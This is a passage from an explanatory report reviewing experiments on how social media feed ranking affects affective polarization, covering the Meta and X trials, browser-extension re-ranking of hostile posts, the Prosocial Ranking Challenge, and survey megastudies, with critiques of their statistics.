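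Another objection is that the trials, like companies' own tests, changed individual users' feeds while their friends kept the usual one. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts by people using the algorithmic feed, which had influenced what those people read and perhaps what they wrote. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that trials of this kind suit outcomes that depend on each individual separately, but are a poor way to study polarization across a whole society.

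Cunningham compares the trials' results with the growth of affective polarization in the United States, which was about 1.1 SD over 40 years. He guesses that social media's total effect is 10 or 20 times larger than the effect these trials would measure, because real exposure lasts longer and involves everyone. An effect of 0.03 SD, about the largest the trials could have missed, would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD. On these figures, social media would have caused at most about half of the increase, though Cunningham says the results are consistent with it having caused all of the growth in polarization.

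He also doubts that the true contribution is anywhere near that large. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online. It has not risen consistently in other countries where social media is widely used. These are good reasons to doubt that feeds are the main cause of the long-term trend, but they don't show whether a different feed could reduce polarization now.

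The Instagram result is also dated, and nobody can now repeat the 2020 trial on the product it tested. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok.

### Turning X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching ranking on as well as off. The Meta trials tested only switching it off, since most of their volunteers had presumably used ranked feeds for years. The researchers didn't need X's help, because in 2023 it let users choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. They recruited people through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed they already used, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer.

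Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had started on the algorithmic feed. About 85% of participants said they mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Effect, in SDs | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| **Engagement** | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| **Conservative policy priorities** | 0.11 | 0.04 |
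| **Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable** | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| **Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine** | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| **Partisanship and affective polarization** | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. The switching-off comparison included about 3,760 people, three times as many as the other, so it should have been large enough to detect a change in opinions of the same size.

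Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did (27% against 22%) and far fewer by news organisations (11% against 27%). It also favoured conservative posts. People who switched it on began to follow more accounts of conservative activists. In the chronological feeds they would have seen afterwards, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, so they continue to see much of the same material.

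This could also explain why switching off ranking had so little effect on Facebook. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may react differently to the algorithm. They were slightly older and better educated than the others. The researchers adjusted for such traits, but not for unmeasured ones such as a desire for control.

Switching the algorithm on didn't raise affective polarization either, so the mechanism doesn't support the claim that engagement ranking makes people dislike the other party. If the ill feeling that readers reported in Milli and colleagues' audit accumulated, seven weeks on the same platform a few months later should have had a visible effect. Either the feelings fade quickly, or people are poor judges of how much a tweet has changed them.

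The shift in opinions may still have moved the parties slightly further apart on the issues, since it seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The trial was too small to confirm this, and a wider gap in opinions doesn't necessarily mean a loss of trust.

### What a chronological feed can't test

A chronological feed ranks posts only by time of posting, an observed signal with no obvious connection to bridging. It removes the engagement objective without replacing it. It can also remove quality scores and penalties, which may be why untrustworthy content rose so much on Facebook.

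The resulting changes may partly cancel out. In the like-minded trial, people with the usual feed saw an average of 267 posts a day. Based on the percentages from the chronological trial, 267 posts in a chronological feed would include about four fewer uncivil ones, but five more from untrustworthy sources and five or six more about politics. If incivility and slanted political news both make people more hostile, the net effect could easily be close to zero. Participants also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so they replaced some engagement-ranked content with engagement-ranked content from other platforms.

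The content of a chronological feed also depends on the platform. The chronological feed had more political content than the ranked feed on Facebook, but slightly less on X (47% of posts against 50%). On X it also had more than twice as many posts from news organisations. Results for chronological feeds therefore partly reflect whom people follow on the platform and how its algorithm had been ranking posts.

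In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) call such changes "diffuse". They moved openly hostile posts instead, and this changed people's feelings. Moving posts based on their content is much closer to what a bridging signal would do. Even so, the effects may be too small for the earlier trials to have detected. Feeds that added or promoted constructive posts reduced Stray and colleagues' index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD, within the ±0.03 SD margin of error that Cunningham gives for the Meta trials.

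## Experiments that re-rank feeds for bridging content

To find out whether a bridging signal works, researchers have to build it into the ranking of real feeds. Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that platforms rarely cooperate with such experiments. Two large trials avoided the need for cooperation by changing feeds inside users' browsers, and both slightly reduced hostility between the American parties.

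### Changing a feed inside the browser

When someone opens X on a computer, X sends the browser a batch of ranked posts. In these trials, an extension in participants' browsers intercepts the batch before it appears and sends the text to the researchers' server. A model there scores the posts, and the server returns them in a new order to a randomly chosen group of participants. Everyone else's posts also go through the server but come back in their original order, so both groups wait equally long for their feeds.

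Stray and colleagues had to make re-ranking work on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Their server took half a second to process each batch of posts, and it could remove posts or add new ones. Ads and posts without text stayed where they were. The researchers increased the delay gradually over each person's first two weeks, before changing any feeds, so that a sudden slowdown wouldn't lead people to uninstall the browser extension.

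Re-ordering can use only the posts the platform has already sent, usually about 50 at a time, and it doesn't work in phone apps.

These experiments randomly assign people to ranking rules, not to individual posts, so the difference between the groups is a causal estimate of the rule's average effect. Suppose a rule removes 20 posts a day from each person's view, and people end up 2 degrees warmer towards the other party. Each of the 20 posts may have done a little harm, or two may have done all of it. The trial result would be the same in both cases, so the score used to select the posts is still a heuristic for the effect of any one post. Some of the benefit may also come from the posts that moved up to fill the gaps.

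### Moving hostile posts down, or up

Piccardi and colleagues ran their trial on X in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and published it in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A language model checked each political post for eight antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. About a third of political posts were hostile, and these made up 10.6% of the average feed.

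The 1,256 participants were split between two experiments, each with its own control group. One experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed. The other added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Both left feeds alone for three days and then changed them for seven. The table compares each treated group with its control group. Warmth, anger and sadness are on scales from 0 to 100.

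| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 727 | 529 |
| **Exposure to hostile posts** | −91% | +23% |
| **Warmth towards the other party, after the trial** | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| **Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed** | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| **Anger, asked in the feed** | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| **Sadness, asked in the feed** | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Either after-trial result would be fairly weak alone. The 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first and from −4.79 to −0.17 degrees for the second. But the two experiments used different people and moved feelings in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicted, so chance is a less likely explanation for both results together.

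The average participant saw 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile. Oddly, removing about 15 of the hostile posts had no more effect than adding about four. The intervals are wide enough that this could be chance. It might also mean that the first few hostile posts of the day cause most of the harm, in which case a platform would have to remove nearly all hostile posts to achieve much.

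Participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. How long the warmth lasted is unknown, because the final survey came the day after the trial. By then the differences in anger and sadness were no longer significant. Piccardi and colleagues argue that a platform would apply the rule continuously, so the effect wouldn't need to last after the rule was removed.

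The trial also had favourable conditions. The researchers accepted only Democrats and Republicans, turned away the quarter or so of applicants whose feeds were less than 5% political, and asked participants to use X in a browser every day. Participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, although the median was 19.

This rule fits Ovadya and Thorburn's definition of bridging because it made people feel warmer towards the other side, even though it didn't add anything meant to build trust.

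### Five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a wider range of signals for longer. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to submit ranking algorithms, and a panel of academics judged the entries. Three winners went into the trial, along with two algorithms that the team chose. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Each participant got either one algorithm on all three platforms or the platforms' own ranking.

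The team's own two algorithms use scores from Google's Perspective API. One ranks posts and comments by the average of six good qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other also subtracts bad ones:

score = good qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Each term is an average of several classifiers. Divisive rhetoric covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and attempts to make people seem inferior or alien. Toxicity here includes insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Suppose an angry but well-argued post scores 0.5 for good qualities, 0.4 for divisive rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity, and a milder post scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The first algorithm ranks the angry post first. The second scores the angry post 0.2 and the milder post 0.35, so it ranks the milder post first.

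Even these fairly simple signals needed changes. The team planned to include a classifier for nuance but dropped it after finding that it mostly detected long comments.

"Challenging stereotypes" replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that go against what people expect of each party, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. "Added news" inserts posts from 95 reliable outlets, a quarter of them left-leaning, half moderate and a quarter right-leaning. These posts match topics the user already sees and make up at most 15% of the feed. "Diverse approval" replaces political posts with ones that a language model predicts both parties will value.

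The table gives the main survey results in standard deviations, and † marks those significant at the 5% level. A negative number in the polarization column is an improvement, but in the last column it means that people reported worse experiences.

| Algorithm | People | Affective polarization | Experience of the platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bridging up** | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| **Bridging up, toxicity down** | 1,400 | −0.042† | −0.016 |
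| **Challenging stereotypes** | 1,391 | −0.020 | −0.064† |
| **Diverse approval** | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| **Added news** | 1,444 | −0.044† | −0.068† |
| **All five together** | 6,980 | −0.027† | −0.038† |

The control group had another 2,729 people. The arms add up to more than the 9,386 participants in the main sample because some people kept the extension for a week without completing the first survey.

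The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. The team compares this with the gap's long-run growth of about 0.6 degrees a year and says the change reverses around two and a half years of polarization. This comparison makes a small change sound bigger than it is, since a gap of 39 degrees is still very wide.

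The trial found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much violence the other side supports. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. This was a secondary outcome, but it is closer to the goal of bridging than most of the others.

### How firm the pooled result is

The 95% interval for the 1.5-degree figure runs from a fall of 3 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so the figure isn't significant at the 5% level. The index it belongs to is significant at that level, probably because averaging in the friendship question reduces the noise.

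The gap narrowed because participants became slightly warmer towards the other party (0.025 SD) and slightly cooler towards their own (0.028 SD), though neither change is significant alone. Someone who likes their own party less but trusts opponents no more than before scores as less polarized, although no bridging has occurred.

Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the preregistration, or public plan filed before the treatments began, lists ten primary outcomes. If the algorithms had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one came out significant. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The polarization result, with a p-value of roughly 0.02, does not meet that threshold, but the finding that people had worse experiences easily does. Still, the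 team designed four of the five algorithms specifically to reduce polarization, so it is reasonable to give that outcome more weight than the rest.

All five algorithms moved polarization in the right direction, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* treats this as a sign that many kinds of algorithm might work. This is weaker support than it seems because all five comparisons use the same control group. If that group became more polarized for unrelated reasons, every algorithm would look helpful.

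Attrition was heavy. The team screened over 250,000 people to get 17,095 installations, and 9,386 people entered the main sample. Only 3,739 answered the final survey in January, when the team had hoped for up to 12,000. Most of those who removed the extension did so in the first week, when everybody still had an unchanged feed, so the algorithms can't have been the reason. After that, people in the treated and control groups completed surveys at almost the same rate, and traits such as initial polarization didn't predict dropping out differently in the two groups. The comparison therefore looks fair, although the people it covers were unusually patient.

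The treatment was also weak. Participants spent roughly ten minutes a day on the three platforms in their desktop browsers, while about half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total. Most of what they saw was probably on their phones, where the extension couldn't change it. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm everywhere, which is plausible, since people in the X trial had far more exposure and changed more.

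The effect may also depend on X. Among people who hadn't used X during the baseline period, polarization fell by only 0.015 SD, which was not significant. A real effect could easily go undetected in that smaller group, but the result is a reason not to assume that the algorithms work equally well on Facebook and Reddit.

The left-leaning sample seems to matter less. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, but the estimated effect was nearly the same for them (−0.026 SD) as for everyone else (−0.032 SD).

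### Diverse approval, as predicted by a language model

The "diverse approval" arm is the most direct test so far of the signal that Ovadya and Thorburn favour, and its effect on polarization was the smallest of the five. Community Notes and Facebook's comment tests used people's recorded reactions. This algorithm had no reactions to use, so a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, predicted them. It rated each post from 1 to 5 for each party, and the post's score was the lower of the two ratings:

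bridging score = min(Republican score, Democratic score)

A post qualified only if each of its scores was at least 3, so a post with a 4 and a 3 qualified but one with a 5 and a 2 did not. The algorithm then replaced every political or social post it identified in the user's feed with a qualifying one, prioritising those with higher scores. If fewer than 15% of the posts were political, it added more.

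The researchers found that their classifier for political posts agreed with human labels 89% of the time, but they didn't systematically validate the bridging scorer. Nobody knows how often real Republicans and Democrats would have agreed with its scores. The trial therefore tested whether the model can predict approval from both sides and also whether seeing posts with that approval makes people less hostile. We can't tell from a null result which one failed. Researchers could check the first cheaply by asking a few hundred people from each party to rate the posts.

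The null result is also weak evidence that there is no effect. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.046 SD to a rise of 0.024 SD, so the true effect could be as large as that of the best arm. If the true effect is 0.011 SD, detecting it would take about 130,000 people in each group, by the simple sample-size formula.

The experiment's design may also have limited the algorithm's effect. The algorithm started a month after the two Perspective algorithms, and another two weeks later on Facebook, so some participants used it only briefly before the pre-election survey. Until 21 October, a bug stopped it from working for people who visited X at its old address, twitter.com. The team also changed the settings several times, widening the range of news sources in October and filtering out local politics from mid-November.

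The replacement posts may have been dull. They came largely from news outlets with little slant, civil society groups, governors and members of Congress, and everyone was shown posts from the same pool, whatever their interests. A score of 3 out of 5 from each side isn't a demanding standard. This would be the problem of bland content again, but nobody has yet published an analysis of the posts that could confirm it.

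A comparison with the trial on X counts against the signal itself. Removing many hostile posts was enough to warm people's feelings in that trial. This algorithm must also have removed many hostile posts when it replaced political ones, yet it produced no detectable change. But unlike the two Perspective algorithms, it did not alter comment threads, where people may see much of the hostility.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

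A ranking signal can also describe a post's author instead of the post itself. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers there don't need a browser extension. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three Bluesky feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of politically extreme users who post a lot.

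Descriptions of the third feed differ on whether it ranked posts by their content. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says that it did not, and that it only reduced the visibility of accounts that engagement ranking would amplify. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) says that it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, the fall in toxicity that both articles present as a success results partly from the feed's design.

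Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained 37% more moral outrage before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. This supports the audits' findings about engagement ranking, and unlike the auditors, the researchers knew exactly how their algorithm worked. After the election, users of the engagement feed also rated their network's dislike of the other party about 4.5 points higher. These ratings describe other people's feelings rather than the users' own, but bridging includes correcting such impressions when they are exaggerated.

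The redesigned feed had less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and its users judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts. It did not significantly change animosity, but the sample was only large enough to detect effects of about 0.2 SD, so the study would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the Challenge's. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the platform is an odd place to study contact between the parties.

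Users of the engagement feed saw more toxic posts but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, underestimated how tolerant their network was of them. Brady suggests that toxic posts attract angry replies, which readers take as a sign of general disapproval.

The most useful finding for designing signals may be that few people reacted to toxic content. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with any, and 5% of them accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. A system that learns what is popular by pooling everyone's reactions could therefore amplify toxic posts because a small minority reacted to them.

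### Balanced upvotes in a miniature feed

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested an observed version of diverse approval. They had about 500 Americans upvote, downvote or pass on 72 short arguments about six topics. Then about 1,000 new people gave their opinion on each topic, read three of the arguments, and gave their opinion again. The ranking used to pick the three arguments was assigned at random.

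The bridging ranking picked the arguments with the most balanced ratio of conservative to liberal upvotes. Personalised engagement ranking picked those that people on the reader's own side had upvoted most. A third ranking counted all upvotes and downvotes together, regardless of the voters' politics. A fourth chose arguments at random, and a fifth was designed to make people's beliefs more accurate.

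The researchers drew 10,000 random groups of 100 readers from each condition and measured how far each group's views converged on three matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. Groups shown the bridging ranking converged more than those shown the personalised engagement ranking in 65% of comparisons, but more than those shown random arguments in only 35%. They also converged less than groups shown the other two rankings in most comparisons.

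The plan counted a win over any one rival as "partial support", and the 2026 version, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, uses the same phrase. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) makes the stronger claim that bridging-based ranking "can help promote consensus". On the 2024 figures, picking arguments at random would have promoted consensus better than bridging-based ranking did. Even the win is uncertain, because each condition had only about 200 readers. The 10,000 groups reuse the same people, so a chance difference between two sets of 200 would show up in most of the groups.

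The signal itself may explain the poor results. A ratio measures the balance of approval but not the amount, so an argument with 20 upvotes from each side ranks above one with 150 from liberals and 130 from conservatives. Ranking by the lower of the two counts, as the Challenge's algorithm did with its predicted scores, would avoid this.

Convergence is also different from bridging, and the experiment is more informative about engagement. Readers gave the personalised engagement feeds the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful, yet those feeds left people further apart, and less accurate about factual questions, than any other ranking. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes the same pattern of upvotes and ratings in the published study.

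### What bridging costs in engagement

Platforms would be unlikely to adopt bridging signals that drove users away. The Challenge has the best evidence on whether they do, because it recorded active time on each platform every day. The table shows the change in minutes per day, again with † marking significance at the 5% level.

| | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bridging up** | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.19 |
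| **Bridging up, toxicity down** | −0.37† | 0.48† | −0.22† |
| **Challenging stereotypes** | −0.46† | 0.36† | −0.14 |
| **Diverse approval** | 0.06 | −0.51† | 0.01 |
| **Added news** | −0.38† | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| **Average use** | about 5.5 | about 3.0 | about 1.8 |

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging needn't conflict with a business built on engagement, but they say they don't know why the platforms differ.

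The researchers present these figures as averages over all five algorithms, but they almost exactly match the estimates for the two Perspective algorithms. A plain average of the five effects on X would be a gain of only 0.13 minutes. The cause is probably the statistical model, which compares people who share a start date. The researchers gave the control group the start date of the two Perspective algorithms, so the pooled estimate had no control group for the other three. The gain on X is therefore real for some algorithms, but the headline figure leaves out diverse approval, which did worst there and cut time on X by about 17%.

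The preregistered measure was total time on all three platforms. It fell by 0.19 minutes a day, with an interval from a loss of 0.4 minutes to a gain of 0.03. This rules out a collapse in use, but a platform would want a much more precise estimate. A loss of 0.4 minutes would be over 4% of average use, whereas Cunningham puts the typical effect of limiting sensitive content on retention at 0.1% or less.

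Desktop time could also be misleading, because it can rise or fall without any change in total use. Someone who dislikes the changed feed can switch to the phone app, which still has the old one, and someone who prefers the changed feed may switch from the phone to desktop.

"Challenging stereotypes" raised the number of likes, shares and other actions on X by about 39%, but its users reported significantly worse experiences across the platforms. The survey asked whether they had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen things that affected them badly or that they considered bad for the world. A company that judged this algorithm by engagement on X would keep it, but might decide otherwise if it surveyed its users. The Challenge team says it never did proper user testing, so a platform could perhaps make the same ideas more pleasant for users.

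In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, demoting hostile posts had no significant effect on engagement. However, people in the treated group liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Both shares rose when hostile posts were added instead. The trial was too small to show whether the drop in likes was real. The researchers think any real effect would be small, but a one-sixth drop in likes would worry most platforms. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones, so replacing them with moderate ones might reduce engagement only slightly.

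After the election, Bluesky users with the redesigned feed reported enjoying the platform more than those with the engagement feed did, even though they rated individual posts as slightly less enjoyable. This is some evidence that a calmer feed need not be boring, although enjoyment doesn't measure how much people use the platform.

### Comparing the effects

The Challenge team compares its 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees from the trial on X and the 0.96 degrees from Levy's experiment with news on Facebook, and sees the beginnings of a replicable result. But the 2.1 degrees is the change in warmth towards the other party alone, while the 1.5 is the change in the gap between the two parties' ratings. If about half of that narrowing came from warmth towards the other side, as the components of the index suggest, the comparable figure for the Challenge is around 0.7 degrees, a third of the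 figure from X.

A lower dose could explain a difference of that size, and so could the longer treatment if the effect is strongest in the first week and then fades. The Challenge surveyed people after three or four months with the changed feed, so its result is more relevant to a permanent change in ranking. Other depolarization treatments had a larger average effect than either result, at 5.4 degrees, but most were one-off messages or conversations whose effects soon disappeared.

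Among the signals in these trials, a hostility score used to demote posts has the best record. It worked in both directions on X. In the Challenge, the algorithm that penalised toxicity reduced polarization, while the one that only rewarded good qualities had no significant effect, though the difference between the two could still be due to chance. Adding news has one significant result from the Challenge and some support from Levy's experiment, but it made users' experiences worse. The evidence is therefore better for reducing divisive content than for promoting content that both sides approve of.

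Demoting hostile posts can now reasonably be called a causal rule, at least for American partisans on X in an election year. The scores used to identify those posts are still heuristic. No trial has randomised posts by score, so we don't know whether a post that expresses five of the eight attitudes does more harm than one that expresses four.

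## Experiments on single messages, and predicting their effects

The feed trials measured the effects of whole ranking rules, but a causal signal for a single post requires an experiment on that post. Researchers routinely run such experiments in surveys, although they choose the messages themselves rather than taking them from a feed.

### Twenty-five messages, one control group

The largest such experiment on political hostility is the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, reported in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) collected 252 ideas from academics and campaigners, picked 25 with the help of 29 experts, and tested them on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant either got one treatment, such as a video, an article or a quiz, or went into a control group. With about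 1,000 people per treatment and 5,601 in the main control group, the study could reliably detect a change of around 2 points on its 100-point scale of partisan animosity.

Half of that scale was the feeling thermometer, and the other half was how much of 50 cents participants gave to a stranger who supported the other party. The control group gave 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents. The treatments that raised thermometer ratings the most also tended to increase giving the most (a correlation of 0.83), so the ratings weren't just polite answers.

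Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity, and the average reduction was 5 points. The four most effective reduced it by 9 to 10.5 points, either by introducing likeable people with different politics or by stressing an identity that both parties share. Two of the treatments that explained why opponents think as they do reduced it by about 2 points each. Telling people how much the parties agree on policy reduced it by a little over 3 points.

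The winner was a video that *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes as a brewery's commercial, nearly four and a half minutes long. In it, pairs of British strangers assemble a bar counter, then learn that they disagree about a political issue such as feminism or climate change, and decide to stay and discuss it over a beer. The video's effect was about half a standard deviation, nearly 20 times the pooled effect of the feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

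A feed could show an advert, but people would watch it differently there. Robb Willer, one of the study's leaders, says in Grossmann's podcast *How to reduce partisan animosity* (2023) that the treatments could take up to eight minutes. The participants also had a reason to pay attention, whereas a user who scrolls past after three seconds would miss the scene with the beer. Voelkel and colleagues add that people outside a survey also see plenty of material that contradicts the message.

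### Which outcome?

The study also measured support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and support for partisan violence. The table shows four treatments whose effects differed across outcomes, and gives the change in points where the paper's text states it.

| Treatment | Partisan animosity | Support for undemocratic practices | Support for partisan violence |
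|---|---|---|---|
| **Article saying most people in both parties are tired of conflict** | −10.2 | rose | no significant change |
| **Writing about a likeable person from the other party** | fell | rose | no significant change |
| **Survey results showing that opponents support democracy more than people think** | fell | −5.8 | −1.6 |
| **Video about countries where democracy collapsed** | fell | −4.7 | +2.3 |

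Based on the same experiment, a platform would put the first article near the top of the feed if it wanted to reduce animosity, but near the bottom if it wanted to reduce support for undemocratic practices. So it isn't enough to call a signal causal without naming the outcome it affects.

A message's effect also depends on who sees it. The video about collapsing democracies included scenes from the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and the rise in support for violence came from the most conservative Republicans. A system deciding whom to show the video to could not detect this from the average effect.

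Voelkel and colleagues correlated the 25 treatments' effects on each pair of outcomes. Treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce distrust of people in general (a correlation of 0.73) and reluctance to have close contact with the other party (0.71). This is fairly reassuring for the thermometer as a measure of bridging, since bridging is about trust and understanding. However, the correlation was only 0.25 for undemocratic practices and −0.02 for violence.

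People who work on polarization didn't expect that. The researchers asked 98 academics and 51 practitioners to forecast the effects, and the forecasts implied a correlation of about 0.5 between animosity and violence. The result may partly reflect the violence scale, on which the control group averaged only 10.8 out of 100 and so had little room to fall. But the study doesn't support designers who assume that warmer feelings will reduce political violence.

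### Two weeks later

About two weeks after the experiment, the researchers surveyed 8,644 participants again, covering ten of the treatments that had reduced animosity. Six of the ten still reduced it. On average, 32% of the original effect remained, so a message that had reduced animosity by 10 points would now reduce it by about 3. The paper equates the average immediate effect with eight years of rising animosity, which makes the treatments look more effective than they are, because the effect mostly wears off within two weeks.

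Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood are more pessimistic in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, the meta-analysis that put the average effect at 5.4 degrees. They also tested the two obvious ways to counter its quick decay. One experiment gave people several treatments in one sitting, and had 3,500 participants according to *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (Olson, 2025). The other, with over 5,000 participants, repeated treatments over time. Neither gave evidence of substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions.

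For ranking, the stacking result may matter more than the decay. A value model adds up scores post by post, which makes sense if the benefits of the posts add up. If ten posts that would each warm someone by 5 degrees on their own warm them by only 6 or 7 together, the tenth post should score much lower than the first. A per-post signal can't reflect that unless it accounts for what the user has already seen. Diminishing returns might also partly explain why months of an altered feed moved the thermometer gap by only 1.5 degrees.

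Holliday and colleagues conclude that short treatments are useful for studying psychology but aren't a scalable solution, and that lasting change will have to come from political elites and structural incentives. This objection applies fully to a platform that only inserts an occasional nice video. It is weaker against bridging-based ranking, because a feed algorithm is a structural incentive, at least for people who write for attention, and a platform can keep it running. Voelkel and colleagues name feed algorithms as a promising way to repeat what works.

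Whether the effects last is also unsettled. Hall, Solomon and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the megastudy, argue in *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments* that a combination of treatments can have lasting effects.

### From tested messages to untested ones

A platform can't run a survey experiment on each of the millions of posts it might show. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand found a way around this in a study of vaccine content on Facebook, published in *Science* in 2024. Allen (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, gives the main figures. The method has four steps:

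1. Show a sample of messages to randomly chosen people and measure how each changes their intention to get vaccinated. The experiments had 18,725 participants in total.
2. Use these results, together with crowdsourced judgments, to build a model that predicts a message's effect from what it is like.
3. Apply the model to 13,206 vaccine-related links from Facebook, nearly all of which nobody had tested.
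4. Multiply each link's predicted effect by the number of times people saw it, and add up the results.

In symbols,

total effect = sum over links of (predicted effect of one view × number of views)

Suppose a false story lowers the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points per view and gets 100,000 views, while a true but alarming story lowers it by 0.3 points and gets 20 million. (The numbers are invented.) Multiplying effect by views gives 150,000 for the false story and 6 million for the true one, so the true story does 40 times as much damage in total.

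The real result was similar. Content that encouraged doubts about vaccines, but that fact-checkers hadn't flagged, had an estimated 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation. Much of it came from mainstream news outlets, according to MIT Sloan (2024). VaccineNation quotes the estimate that, without this content, vaccination intentions could have been 2.3 points higher on average among Facebook's 233 million American users, leading to about 3 million more vaccinations. A 2.3-point increase would be 5.4 million more people intending to get vaccinated, so the estimate implies that a little over half of them would have followed through. The estimate covers only links, so it is a lower bound if videos, photos and plain text had effects in the same direction.

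Steps 1 to 3 are a template for a predicted causal signal, the type with the fewest examples so far in the observed/predicted and causal/heuristic table. To adapt the template to bridging, researchers would measure how a few hundred political posts change thermometer ratings, instead of vaccination intentions, and train a model to predict the effects of new posts. The predicted effect of one view could go into the value model. Step 4 evaluates the whole feed, so it provides a metric.

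Pooling what the tested messages have in common makes the experiments much more efficient. If each of the 18,725 people had seen either one particular message or nothing, the experiments could have detected an effect of about 0.04 SD, but only for that message. With pooling, the model uses data from the same people to estimate effects for thousands of links. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes Allen as saying that the method estimates "the effect of each piece of content on Facebook". For an untested link, though, this is an estimate for links of that kind, and two links with the same inputs to the model get the same score even if one is far more persuasive.

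Selection is one of several problems that could break the method, all of which would be at least as troublesome for bridging. Facebook didn't show the links to a random sample of its users. If sceptical stories mostly reached people who had already decided against the vaccine, multiplying an average effect by views overstates the harm, because those people had little intention left to lose. Likewise, a post that warms the average participant by 2 degrees may do nothing for the already friendly users whom the ranking system picks to see it.

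Context also differs between an experiment and a feed. People in an experiment read a message because the experimenter shows it to them. In a feed, the message might come with a relative's sneering comment, and it replaces another post whose effect the experiment didn't measure. Step 4 also counts a person's fifth view as much as their first, whereas the stacking and booster experiments suggest that later views should count for less, at least for messages about the other party. The effects of repeated alarming headlines could conceivably build on each other instead.

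Political posts also go out of date faster than vaccine stories. A model trained on posts about a budget dispute in spring may be poor at predicting the effects of posts about an assassination attempt in summer, so the platform would need to keep running new experiments.

### Asking a language model instead

A cheaper method is to simulate the participants with a language model. The researcher gives the model a description of a respondent, a message and a survey question, and records its answer. The predicted effect is the difference between the average answers with and without the message.

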